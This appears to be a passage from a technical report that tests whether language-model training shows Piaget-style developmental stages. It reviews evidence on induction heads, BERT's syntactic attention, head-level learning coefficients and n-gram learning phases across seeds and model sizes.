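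A slow learner would produce a similar pattern, since it would lag behind the mixture in both directions. The remedy is to repeat the experiment with slower changes. A gap caused by lag should shrink towards zero, whereas hysteresis should leave a gap over a wide range of speeds. (With enough noise and time, a network might escape from its old state early, so very slow changes could eventually remove that gap too.)

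A test that needs less compute is to disturb the network slightly at checkpoints just before a boundary, then resume training from disturbed and undisturbed copies on the same data. In the cusp model, the network is in a stable state until the jump, so a small disturbance should fade, though more slowly the closer the checkpoint is to the jump. On a plateau near a saddle, a disturbance in the direction of growth should not fade. In Saxe and colleagues' equation, doubling a mode's tiny strength on the plateau makes its rapid growth begin about 0.35/*s* earlier.

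## Whether behaviours change together

The criterion of concurrence requires several abilities to change together, so a jump in one ability isn't enough to count as a stage. Researchers have good evidence that a network's behaviour can change together with the mechanism that produces it, but much weaker evidence that different behaviours change together. None of the studies below was designed to test concurrence, so applying the criterion to their results is this report's interpretation.

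### Comparing dates

To test for concurrence, researchers would separately estimate when each behaviour changes, and how uncertain each estimate is. They would then check whether the changes are closer together in time than either chance or a shared outside cause would make them.

The date assigned to a change depends partly on the rule researchers use. Suppose a score follows an S-shaped curve and takes 1,000 steps to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. Researchers would date the change about 300 steps before the midpoint if they used the point of greatest acceleration, but 500 steps after it if they used the point where the score reaches 90%. Two behaviours with identical curves could therefore seem 800 steps apart if researchers used a different rule for each.

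It is also hard to say how often unrelated behaviours would change together by chance. If five such behaviours changed at random times on a logarithmic scale from step 100 to step 100,000, all five changes would fall within a factor of two of each other about 0.05% of the time. But if networks do most of their learning of every kind between steps 1,000 and 10,000, this would happen about 3% of the time. Tests that overlap in content would agree even more often.

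An outside cause is anything that speeds up or slows down all learning, such as a change in the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. Two otherwise unrelated abilities will both barely improve while the learning rate is close to zero. The best way to rule out such a cause is to shift one behaviour without changing the general speed of learning, and see whether the others change too.

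### Grammar in BERT

BERT learns by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained it with three seeds and followed its grasp of grammar. (They are not the group that studied the toy model with polygons.)

Linguists can describe a sentence as a tree in which each word depends on another. In "The tired cyclist ate soup", "tired" depends on "cyclist", and both "cyclist" and "soup" depend on "ate". Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in one type of dependency, which Chen and colleagues call *syntactic attention structure*. They measured it by picking the best head for each type and counting how often its strongest attention linked the right pair of words.

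The researchers measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other is nearly identical but wrong, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

In all three runs, the attention structure rose abruptly as the loss began a steep drop, which lasted from about step 20,000 to about step 30,000. The structure then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and the BLiMP score turned sharply upward later in the drop. Scores on most kinds of grammar in BLiMP improved at that point, though some had got worse earlier, when the attention structure rose. Scores on most tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that require a little extra training, improved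 when the attention structure rose.

Behaviour therefore improved in two bursts during one drop in the loss. A segmentation based on the loss would probably put both bursts in a single period, and treating them as concurrent means accepting a gap of several thousand steps. The agreement within BLiMP is more promising, but it comes from comparing separate curves with the onset of the average score. Dating the onset for each kind of grammar separately would be a stricter test.

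An outside cause seems unlikely here. The learning rate had finished its initial rise, or *warm-up*, at step 10,000, and the changes still looked abrupt when Chen and colleagues measured them against the distance the parameters had moved instead of the number of training steps.

They also intervened by adding a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table gives the average scores after 100,000 and 300,000 steps.

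| Treatment of the attention structure | GLUE at 100,000 | BLiMP at 100,000 | GLUE at 300,000 | BLiMP at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the sharp rise in BLiMP scores. When Chen and colleagues suppressed it only briefly, the structure appeared earlier than usual, and with longer suppression it appeared later and more weakly. Each time, grammar improved after the structure appeared. This is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the structure or on something close to it, because the intervention did not change the learning rate or batch size.

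The same table is evidence against treating gains on GLUE and BLiMP as parts of one stage. Suppression left GLUE almost normal by step 300,000 but did lasting damage to BLiMP, while promotion did the reverse. Psychologists who study brain damage call this pattern a double dissociation and take it as a sign that two abilities rely on different things. The results come from only three seeds per treatment, and promoting the structure also made the model much worse at its basic task. Still, two abilities that improve close together in ordinary training can evidently be separated.

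The mechanism is uncertain for two reasons. First, across 25 separately trained BERT models, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar, possibly because the structure only has to pass some threshold, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Second, grammatically related words are often close together, so penalising attention between them may impair the model's use of nearby words in general. In the suppressed models, words did attend less to their nearest neighbours.

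Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found the same order in models that read from left to right. Syntactic attention rose suddenly, and then performance on BLiMP improved.

### Short and long contexts

Chen and colleagues also tested how well BERT predicts a hidden word from extracts of different lengths. They took the extracts from 1,000 documents, hid one token in each, and recorded the probability BERT gave the correct token. In ordinary training, performance improved at every length at the same time, around when the attention structure appeared. When they suppressed the structure, performance improved on the longest extracts first, then on progressively shorter ones.

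The simultaneous improvement looks like concurrence, but the researchers warn that the spacing of the checkpoints may explain it. They saved checkpoints less often later in training, when the attention structure appears, than earlier, when the suppressed model improves. If several improvements are spread over 2,000 steps and the checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart, all the improvements will fall between the same two checkpoints 60% of the time, but this can't happen if the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

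Improvements at different lengths are also not independent. Short and long extracts both contain the hidden word's immediate neighbours, so a model that gets better at using those neighbours should improve at every length. The researchers may therefore have measured one change several times. The suppressed runs are more informative because they show that a model can improve with long extracts before it improves with short ones.

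### Induction heads and in-context learning

The best-known case of a behaviour changing with its mechanism comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, a measure Hoogland and colleagues later adopted. Before about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the difference was under 0.15. By 5 billion it was about 0.4, which means the correct token got roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The difference then stayed about the same for the rest of training.

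Induction heads formed in the same window, in models of many sizes. One-layer models, which can't form them, never got much better at in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues checked that no scheduled change in the learning rate, such as the end of warm-up, fell in this window. They also found that the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage that had already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice, which is an error that induction heads should cause.

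Two interventions strengthened the case. The researchers first changed the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token as well as the current one, which allows even a single layer to do what an induction head does. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and larger models developed it earlier than they had without the change. The researchers also removed individual heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads.

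Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence was weaker for large models. They had only 15 checkpoints for each large model and did not test the effect of removing heads. They also suggested that models might learn something more general at this point, such as how to combine heads in different layers, and that this could produce both the induction heads and other sources of in-context learning.

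Later experiments on small models support the link between the heads and the behaviour. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a model so simple that 19 quantities can summarise its training. Three of them make up an induction head, and their growth drove the fall in the loss. When the researchers let only those three change, the head emerged slightly sooner. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that holding parts of a network's activity fixed during training revealed three smaller circuits that together determine when the head forms.

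But "in-context learning" covers at least two behaviours. One is the fall in loss over the course of a text, which Olsson and colleagues measured. The other is *few-shot learning*, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

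They looked at induction heads and at *function-vector heads*, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. Adding this output to a model's computation can make the model do the task without useful examples. Since the two kinds of head overlap somewhat, Yin and Steinhardt disabled the strongest heads of one kind while sparing the strongest of the other. Without function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy fell a long way. In models with more than a billion parameters, losing the induction heads did no more harm than losing random ones. The fall in loss along a text showed the opposite pattern in the larger models, though the difference shrank with size. (*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) also uses random heads for comparison. This is a necessary control, because losing any heads might do some damage.)

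Induction and few-shot learning also develop at different speeds. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared near step 1,000 and function-vector heads near step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as the induction heads appeared, then kept rising gradually throughout training. A researcher who compared only the starting times would conclude that the two behaviours changed together, although induction was nearly complete when few-shot accuracy had barely started to rise. The comparison used only eight checkpoints, so even the shared starting time is approximate.

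### A common clock

Olsson and colleagues thought it very unlikely that two sharp changes would coincide by accident in so many models. That seems right if the models are independent pieces of evidence, but they may not be. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that an equation with no term for model size predicts when induction heads appear:

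U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

U is the number of training steps, B the number of sequences in a batch, and C the length of each sequence in tokens. Doubling the batch size makes the heads appear after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. In models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed times of appearance had a correlation of 0.986. In six set-ups repeated with three seeds, the heads appeared at similar times across seeds.

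If the point in training when two abilities appear depends on the training set-up and not on the model's size, they will appear in the same order and the same distance apart in every size trained the same way, even if they are unrelated. Finding this pattern in ten sizes is therefore closer to one piece of evidence that the abilities are linked than to ten.

Changing the batch size doesn't solve this problem, because it changes the pace of training as a whole. Aoyama and Wilcox varied it while studying how well a model's probabilities predict the time people take to read each word. These predictions improve early in training, peak, and often get worse. On three of four collections of reading times, the peak came at about the same point in training as syntactic attention and induction heads appeared, even when different batch sizes moved that point a long way. But all three could have shifted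 together only because the pace of training changed.

Their other experiments gave less clear results. They disabled heads one at a time, and none of the 200 correlations they calculated between a head's specialisation and its effect on the fit remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Suppressing syntactic attention during training generally reduced the later decline, while suppressing induction had mixed effects. One-layer models can't form induction heads but showed the decline too, so induction heads are not necessary for it, even though the timing matches well.

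A better intervention would change when one ability appears without changing the overall pace of training. Aoyama and colleagues came close to this. They kept the batch size and sequence length the same but selected training text with fewer repeated pairs of tokens, and the induction heads formed more slowly or not at all. Researchers could train a model this way and test whether its grammar still improved at the usual point in training.

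### Many behaviours in PolyPythias

The widest set of behavioural measurements comes from the 50 PolyPythias runs. Van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions and on gender agreement, one of the topics in BLiMP. They also used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict properties such as a word's part of speech from the network's internal signals.

Gender agreement began to improve between steps 100 and 1,000, while the models developed a strong preference for male words. Around step 1,000, accuracy began to rise on the easier multiple-choice questions, as did the probes' scores on seven kinds of information, including grammatical relations, names and sentiment. The timing was similar for every model size and nearly every seed. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that core semantic functions emerge at a consistent stage of training. They point out that step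 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, is close to where Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form.

This evidence comes closest to showing many abilities changing together, but two features of the experiment could produce much of the agreement.

The learning rate was still warming up and reached its maximum only near step 2,000. If it rose linearly from zero, the first 100 steps changed the network about as much as 2.5 steps at the full rate, and the first 1,000 about as much as 250. Almost no behaviour could therefore improve before step 100.

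Warm-up also shrinks the relative gaps between the steps at which abilities appear. Suppose that one ability needs the equivalent of 10 full-rate steps and another needs 100. They would appear at about steps 200 and 630, so the second ability needs ten times as much training but appears only about three times as late. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the rate at which the internal representations changed roughly followed the learning rate.

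The spacing of the checkpoints also changes at step 1,000. Up to that point, the step number roughly doubles from one checkpoint to the next, but afterwards the researchers tested behaviour at step 3,000 and then only every 10,000 steps. If a score is flat up to step 1,000 and higher at step 3,000, the line on the graph starts to rise at step 1,000, even if the change began at step 2,500. Every ability that started to improve between those two checkpoints would therefore seem to have started at the same time.

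More seeds don't help with either problem, because all 50 runs use the same warm-up and checkpoints. If the dates varied enough between seeds, researchers could test whether runs that gained one ability early also gained the others early. Van der Wal and colleagues say that the early transitions in their hidden Markov model may be too uniform for such comparisons, and that linking the transitions to circuits may require interventions.

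Neither confound is evidence that the abilities appeared at different times. One check that would take fairly little compute is to retrain one of the small models with a much shorter warm-up, saving it every 50 steps up to step 3,000. If gender agreement, question answering and the probes still began to improve within a few checkpoints of each other, the evidence for concurrence would be much stronger. If they began to improve further apart, the original schedule had made them start together.

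### One mechanism for many behaviours

The link between induction heads and the fall in loss over the course of a text survives most of these objections, because when researchers changed the mechanism, the behaviour changed too. The same is roughly true of syntactic attention and grammar. But a mechanism and the behaviour it produces are too closely related for their changing together to show that a general stage exists. If a child learns to count and can then say how many apples are on the table, nobody would call the second a separate ability that arrived at the same time.

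A general stage would need one change inside the network that supports several otherwise unrelated behaviours. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might be learning to combine heads across layers, which is a good candidate because many abilities could depend on it. Their altered architecture can be used to test this, because it lets a single head do what normally takes two. In larger models, induction then arrives early, without the model first having to learn to combine heads. If other abilities that need several layers also arrived early, induction itself would be helping to produce them. If they arrived together at their usual time, that would point to a separate, more general change. If they arrived at scattered times, their apparent connection with induction heads would have been mostly a coincidence of timing.

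## Whether layers, heads and components change together

Piaget thought of a stage as one organised whole. Concurrence is a test of that idea in behaviour, and *structural coherence* is a test of it in the system's internal parts. In a network, structural coherence requires that a boundary in a measure of the whole network also appear in its layers and heads at about the same step. It also requires that the parts come to depend on one another, so that disabling one interferes with what the others do. None of the researchers below set out to test for coherence, and they might not accept its application to their results.

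The first requirement matters because a total can change when most of its parts don't. A firm's wage bill can jump because every department gave raises or because one department hired fifty people. Similarly, the sudden appearance of syntactic attention in BERT shows that some of its attention heads changed, but not whether the rest did.

### Measuring one head at a time

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024; not the group that timed the learning of individual tokens) adapted the LLC to measure one part of a network. The *weight-refined* LLC disturbs only the weights of one attention head, rather than all the parameters. The *data-refined* LLC calculates the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code. Researchers can combine the two to measure how much one head matters for code.

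A refined LLC of 5 can be read as meaning that it takes about five more bits of information to specify weights with half as much excess loss. In the small language model that Wang and colleagues studied, the second-layer heads with higher refined LLCs at the end of training had memorised more *multigrams*, which are common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps.

However, the heads' curves are not independent. Suppose a network has only two parameters, a and b, and its loss is (ab)². If b is fixed at 0, the loss is zero whatever a is, so the refined LLC of a is 0. If b is fixed at 1, the loss is a², and the refined LLC of a at its minimum is 1/2. So a's curve can rise when only b has moved, and a bend that many heads share may come from a change in one of them. The parameters' refined LLCs also needn't add up to the network's LLC. When both parameters are 0, each has a refined LLC of 0,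 but the LLC of the pair is 1/2.

### Heads that turn at different times

Wang and colleagues used the same training run as Hoogland and colleagues. The heads' curves looked alike at first and then diverged. A clustering program sorted the curves into groups that matched what the heads do: previous-token heads, a head that attends to the current token, induction heads, and *multigram heads*, the name for all the others. The match could be partly luck, because each layer has only eight curves and Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by eye. But groups fitted to this run also sorted most of the heads correctly in three further runs.

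Heads that do different jobs therefore develop differently, which fits poorly with the idea of one boundary for all of them. Even the two induction heads formed several thousand steps apart, and the later one came to specialise in patterns with punctuation and special characters, as in code. The researchers disabled each head in turn and found that the two began contributing to in-context learning at different times. The refined LLC of the two heads together, measured on code, had a peak where the model's overall in-context learning stopped improving. At least in this case, a single event in a measure of a larger unit corresponded to two events in its parts.

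The layers also change at different times. Wang and colleagues measured how much each head mattered for the simple predictions that a one-layer model can make. This importance began to fall for the first layer's multigram heads during LM3, between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while it was still rising for the second-layer heads. It didn't begin to fall for the second-layer heads until LM5, at least 8,500 steps later.

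On Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, several human languages and other text, the data-refined LLC curve for the whole network was mostly the original curve shifted up or down. Only code gave a clearly different curve. This shows that the network's overall degeneracy depends little on the choice of text, but it can't show that the heads change together, because the sampler perturbs all of them at once.

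### Heads that come to depend on one another

The evidence for the second demand is better. Early in training, the multigram heads in both layers seem to memorise simple sequences independently. Around the end of LM3, the first-layer multigram heads begin to forget some of these sequences and to pass information to the second layer instead. For example, at step 8,500 one first-layer head helped to complete words such as "transient" and "Fitzgerald". By the end of training, it had stopped doing this and instead supported a second-layer head that closes brackets.

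Composition scores, which Hoogland and colleagues also used to trace the early connections of the induction heads, show the same change. The scores between the two layers' multigram heads fell during LM2 and rose together during LM4. Wang and colleagues then tested the connection by disabling only the first-layer multigram heads' effect on the bracket head. For nested brackets, this began to raise the loss at the point in training where they expected the dependence to start. For brackets without nesting, it did some harm during LM4 but had little effect by the end.

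The induction heads also formed during LM4, so two reorganisations happened in this stage, each involving both layers. This makes LM4 the best candidate for a coherent stage. However, the composition scores between multigram heads and induction heads began to fall at the same time. The network was dividing into two specialised circuits, which is more like differentiation in embryology than the formation of one overall structure.

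The two changes might still have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine heads across layers, which Olsson and colleagues suggested and which both circuits need. They might also be linked because the previous-token heads began as ordinary multigram heads. When these heads changed function, other heads had to take over their original function or the model would have lost it.

### How each head responds to each kind of token

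In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same network with a measure called *susceptibility*, which describes how a component would respond to a small change in the data. The susceptibility of a head is, up to a constant, the rate at which its refined LLC would change if a particular token became slightly more common after a particular context.

In practice, nobody has to alter the data. The researchers disturb the network's weights at random and record how two quantities vary together:

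χ = −Cov[ΔL, ℓ − L]

Here L is the overall loss, ΔL is its rise when only the chosen head's weights change, and ℓ is the loss on the token in question. If the weight changes that raise L also make this token especially hard to predict, χ is negative, and the researchers say the head *expresses* the token. If those changes make the token easier to predict, χ is positive, and the head *suppresses* it.

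Each token in its context gets 16 numbers, one for each head. Wang, Baker and colleagues calculated these for 260,000 tokens and applied principal component analysis. The first component, in which all the heads respond in the same direction, accounted for 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% at the end of training. If every pair of heads were equally correlated, these figures would mean correlations of about 0.99 and 0.95.

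This agreement among the heads is weaker evidence of coherence than it first appears. It was already present at step 900, before most of the known structure had formed, and it weakened slightly as that structure appeared. It may also arise because disturbing any head easily spoils the predictions for some tokens. The changes in the remaining 1% to 5% of the variance are more relevant to stages.

Most of the organisation by type of token appeared after step 900. In both layers, the average susceptibility for spaces, line breaks and similar tokens began to fall around step 1,000. The average for induction tokens, which complete a repeated pattern, began to rise slowly around step 2,000 and rapidly shortly before step 10,000, also in both layers. Among induction tokens, the second component's share of the variance grew from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500. The heads of the induction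 circuit stand out in this component.

The two layers change together in how they respond to a given kind of token, but the changes for spaces and repeated patterns start at different steps. The slow rise from step 2,000 also continues past the boundary at step 6,500 without any obvious interruption.

### Does the map show more than the data hold?

The most striking results in *Embryology of a Language Model* are pictures made with UMAP, a program that draws points from a many-dimensional space in two or three dimensions, keeping close neighbours close as far as possible. When the points are coloured by token type, they look like a long striped snake. The snake is thin at step 900, and its colours are still jumbled at step 9,000. At step 17,500 it is thicker and has clear stripes. By the end of training, a "fin" of spacing tokens sticks out of its back.

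UMAP distorts large distances and spreads points more evenly than they are in the original data. If it considers too few neighbours, it can also show clusters that don't exist. Wang, Baker and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that didn't appear throughout. They also checked the thickening against the variance figures above, which don't depend on UMAP.

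The fin needs more caution. It disappears in a plot of the first three principal components, so it must be separated by the fourth or later ones, each of which explains at most 0.33% of the variance. The fin is probably real, because the heads' average responses change steadily with the number of spaces before the token. But the map makes it look like a major feature when it accounts for very little of the variation. The tokenizer often treats spaces as separate tokens, which may also explain the fin's prominence.

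The pictures are also weak evidence for boundaries between stages. The researchers chose four checkpoints at the ends of stages they already knew about, and pictures of a steadily changing network would also differ from one another. The curves of average susceptibility cover the whole training run, so they are better for showing when changes happened.

Four runs with different seeds ended with a similar organisation, with similar tokens in similar places and a spacing fin in each, but different heads were responsible. The induction circuit used two second-layer induction heads in two of the runs and one in the other two. The fin also formed differently, with a cluster of spacing tokens breaking away from the body in the first two runs but not in the other two. If coherence belongs to the overall arrangement, it can persist even when the roles of individual heads change completely.

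### Circuits that replace their heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found something similar within single runs. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. For each of four simple tasks, they looked for the *circuit*, the smallest set of connections that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupt the rest.

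The task analysed most closely uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". *Name-mover heads* copy the right name, while *copy-suppression heads* make the repeated name less likely. A third group uses information from heads that detect repetition to keep the name-mover heads from copying the repeated name.

In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens (roughly step 1,900) and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion (roughly step 14,000). Another head helped to continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" but lost this role late in training, just as a different head took it up. Performance hardly changed. Tigges and colleagues also measured how much the model's performance on the name task depended on each step of the algorithm, and found no large shift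 after the circuit formed.

Whether the stages are coherent depends on what counts as structure. Individual heads change roles at scattered times, which counts against coherence. But Piaget's structures were forms of organisation, and a network's organisation can persist when one head replaces another in a role. The replacements also suggest that the parts depend on each other, since something must cause one head to take over a function that another loses. Tigges and colleagues mention self-repair as a possible reason but leave the mechanism open.

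It is less certain that the algorithm is stable than that performance is. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked for the types of head they had found at the end of training, then measured how much those types mattered. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, so other processes could have come and gone unnoticed. The tasks were also simple enough for small models, and harder tasks might allow several algorithms.

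### Following features with crosscoders

A head can do several jobs, so researchers have also tried to follow smaller units. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a network's internal signals as combinations of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Some features have a recognisable meaning, such as "plural noun". If researchers fit a new dictionary to every checkpoint, they can't easily tell which features correspond. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that dictionaries trained with different seeds learn partly different features. A *crosscoder* avoids the matching problem by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. Each feature then has a separate direction in the network's signals at each checkpoint.

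Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied crosscoders to three language models with about a billion parameters each. They estimated how much each feature helped the model to make verbs agree with their subjects, then divided its effect at one checkpoint by the total of its effects at all of them. Here are three of the features they found in Pythia:

| Feature | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
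|---|---|---|---|
| The word-piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy on agreement rose from near 50% to over 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed level, while the features kept changing. The last two checkpoints shared many important features, but others mattered almost only at one of them. In general, detectors for grammatical categories replaced detectors for particular word-pieces.

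A comparable change took place in BLOOM, a multilingual model. Between 55 billion and 341 billion training tokens, its languages came to share many more of their ten most important features. This was clearest for languages in Latin script, while Hindi and Arabic kept more features of their own. Merging separate systems into a common one is the kind of reorganisation Piaget had in mind, but BLOOM's behaviour barely changed, with similar accuracy at both points.

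We can't tell whether the changes happened all at once. Bayazit and colleagues compared at most three checkpoints at a time, and the gap between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens covers 94% of Pythia's training. One general reorganisation or thousands of unrelated changes would give the same results. They also chose checkpoints where accuracy or internal signals shifted, and examined only the middle layer. *Learning to Read Out* applies crosscoding to the final weight matrix, which turns internal signals into predictions. Using both methods on the same closely spaced checkpoints would show whether the middle and the end of a network change together.

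### One reorganisation or several timetables?

A whole-network measure can have clear boundaries even if every part follows its own timetable. Suppose that a network has two heads and that their complexities simply add up. The table shows the change per 1,000 steps:

| Steps | Head A | Head B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5,000 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| 5,000–7,000 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| 7,000–10,000 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

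The total has three stages, with boundaries at steps 5,000 and 7,000, but head A's behavior doesn't change at either boundary. If A rose twice as fast, the total would never fall, and the middle stage would disappear even though head B behaved as before.

Something like this may explain LM3, the short period when the LLC of the whole language model fell. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues report that some of their runs had no LM3, although the refined LLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2 in every run. Hoogland and colleagues found LM3 in all five of their runs, and the two studies used slightly different sampler settings. The fall also flattened out on several kinds of text, and a measure of the model's total curvature changed at steps 900 and 8,500 but not at 6,500. The LLC changes direction at the boundaries of LM3, which made them seem secure. These changes are weak evidence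 of a general reorganisation if the direction depends on a close balance between rising and falling parts.

LM4 is a better candidate, because two circuits took shape in both layers while the heads' responses to different tokens separated. But it lasts from step 8,500 to step 17,000, long enough for the two induction heads to form several thousand steps apart. On present evidence, it looks more like a period of several changes with some shared causes than a single change across the whole network.

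To distinguish between the two readings, researchers could restart training from just before LM4, penalize induction attention, and track the multigram heads. If these heads still formed their circuit on time, the timing of the two changes would be independent. If they stalled, the multigram circuit would depend on induction. If they formed it early, the two circuits had probably been competing for the same heads, and that competition would explain why the stage looks unified.

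## Whether stages come in the same order in every run

Invariant sequence has the strongest support of all the criteria. Networks with different seeds, sizes, architectures and training texts tend to learn the same things in the same order, even when the timing differs. For example, the first four stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in language-model training came in the same order in all five runs. The clearest exceptions are the two unstable PolyPythias runs, which returned to an earlier state.

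But a fixed order is interesting only if it could have been different. The machine-learning researchers below don't apply Piaget's criterion themselves.

### Short sequences before long ones

The broadest evidence concerns n-grams. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared language models' predictions with simple statistics of their training text. It covered 1,418 checkpoints from about 80 training runs. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and were trained on either the Pile or OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Most were transformers, but some were Mamba or RWKV models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token.

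The researchers took about 78,000 sentence openings that occurred in neither collection and recorded the probability each instance gave to the last word. They then calculated n-gram probabilities for the same words, with n from 1 to 5. (A *unigram* probability is simply how common the word is.)

In every kind of model, the correlation with unigram probabilities peaked first, and the correlations with longer n-grams then peaked in order of length. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. The timing varied a good deal. Larger Pythia models generally went through the changes earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes went through them later. Piaget's criterion allows these differences because it concerns only the order.

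In a second analysis, Michaelov and colleagues predicted the log-probability the models gave each word from three heuristics: the word's unigram probability, its 5-gram probability, and how close it was in meaning to the words before it. Together these explained up to 98% of the variance. Training had three phases. The weight of unigram probability rose in the first and fell in the second, as the weight of 5-gram probability increased. In the third, all the weights changed more slowly.

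The 98% figure comes from the end of the first phase, when the models predicted mostly by word frequency. After that, the heuristics explained less of the variance, though still at least half in the largest models.

The stages come in a clear order, but their boundaries are unclear because the peaks overlap. A model whose predictions correlate best with trigrams still correlates with bigrams. The boundary between the first two phases is a turning point, but the third phase begins when change slows down, which doesn't identify a particular step. Someone who counted the peaks in the first analysis could divide the same runs into five periods instead of three.

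The evidence from other architectures covers only early training. The Mamba and RWKV models trained for 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of these models and the transformers trained alongside them correlated at 0.93 or more across architectures, so architecture seems to matter little at first. All of these models saw the same text at the same steps, so this comparison can't show whether the order of the text matters.

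### Agreement between seeds

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how closely runs with different seeds agree. They took five PolyPythias runs at each of the five sizes and compared their predictions on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They found four phases:

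| Approximate steps | Agreement between seeds | The models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Hardly changes | Nearly the same probability for every token |
| 16–256 | Rises sharply | Approach token frequencies |
| 256–2,000 | Falls sharply | Begin to use context |
| 2,000 onwards | Rises slowly in larger models | Make better use of earlier text |

The third phase is surprising because the loss keeps falling throughout, so the runs are all getting closer to the true distribution while moving away from one another. For example, if "a cup of" is followed equally often by "tea" and "coffee", one run may learn to predict "tea" first while another learns to predict "coffee". Both then predict better than they did from word frequency alone, but their predictions are less alike.

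The phases come in the same order, but not every network completes them. The smallest models never really reach the fourth phase. Their agreement levels off, and they end training about as similar to one another as they began. Runs agree well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but on rare tokens they end further apart than they started.

These phases also describe a group of runs rather than a single network, because they are defined by how much the runs agree with each other. They would be stages in Piaget's sense only if each matched a way of functioning in the individual network. The first two do, because a researcher can check whether one network's predictions are close to uniform or to token frequencies. The third is harder to interpret, because the runs use context in different ways.

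Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that warm-up, which ends at about the step where the fourth phase begins, may have distorted the results. They found a broadly similar pattern on BLiMP, and the last two phases also appeared in MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with different seeds. MultiBERT has no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000, so they couldn't have seen the first two phases there. Michaelov and colleagues used the same Pythia runs, among others, so the two studies are not independent.

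### Orders that logic guarantees

Brainerd used the term *measurement sequence* for an order that is fixed by definition, because each later item consists of the one before it plus something new. He thought that many of Piaget's sequences were of this kind. Multiplication, for example, is repeated addition. If we test enough schoolchildren, we will find some who can do both, some who can do neither, and some who can only add. If a child appeared to multiply without being able to add, we would conclude that one of the tests was faulty.

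We still need to explain how children learn to add and multiply, but not why they learn in that order. Such an order can be universal without reflecting any stage of mental development. For example, everyone learns to multiply before learning to differentiate polynomials because differentiating them requires multiplication, but this is hardly evidence that the brain matures through a multiplication stage and then a differentiation stage.

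Brainerd argued that a universal order can't by itself establish that stages exist, because some universal orders have nothing to do with stages. He didn't claim that all of Piaget's sequences were of this kind. He also saw some value in research on measurement sequences, since an apparent exception can reveal errors in the tests.

The order of n-grams is close to a measurement sequence. Suppose a model knows how often word c follows each pair of words a and b. It can then calculate how often c follows b alone by averaging over the first word:

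P(c | b) = Σₐ P(a | b) · P(c | a, b)

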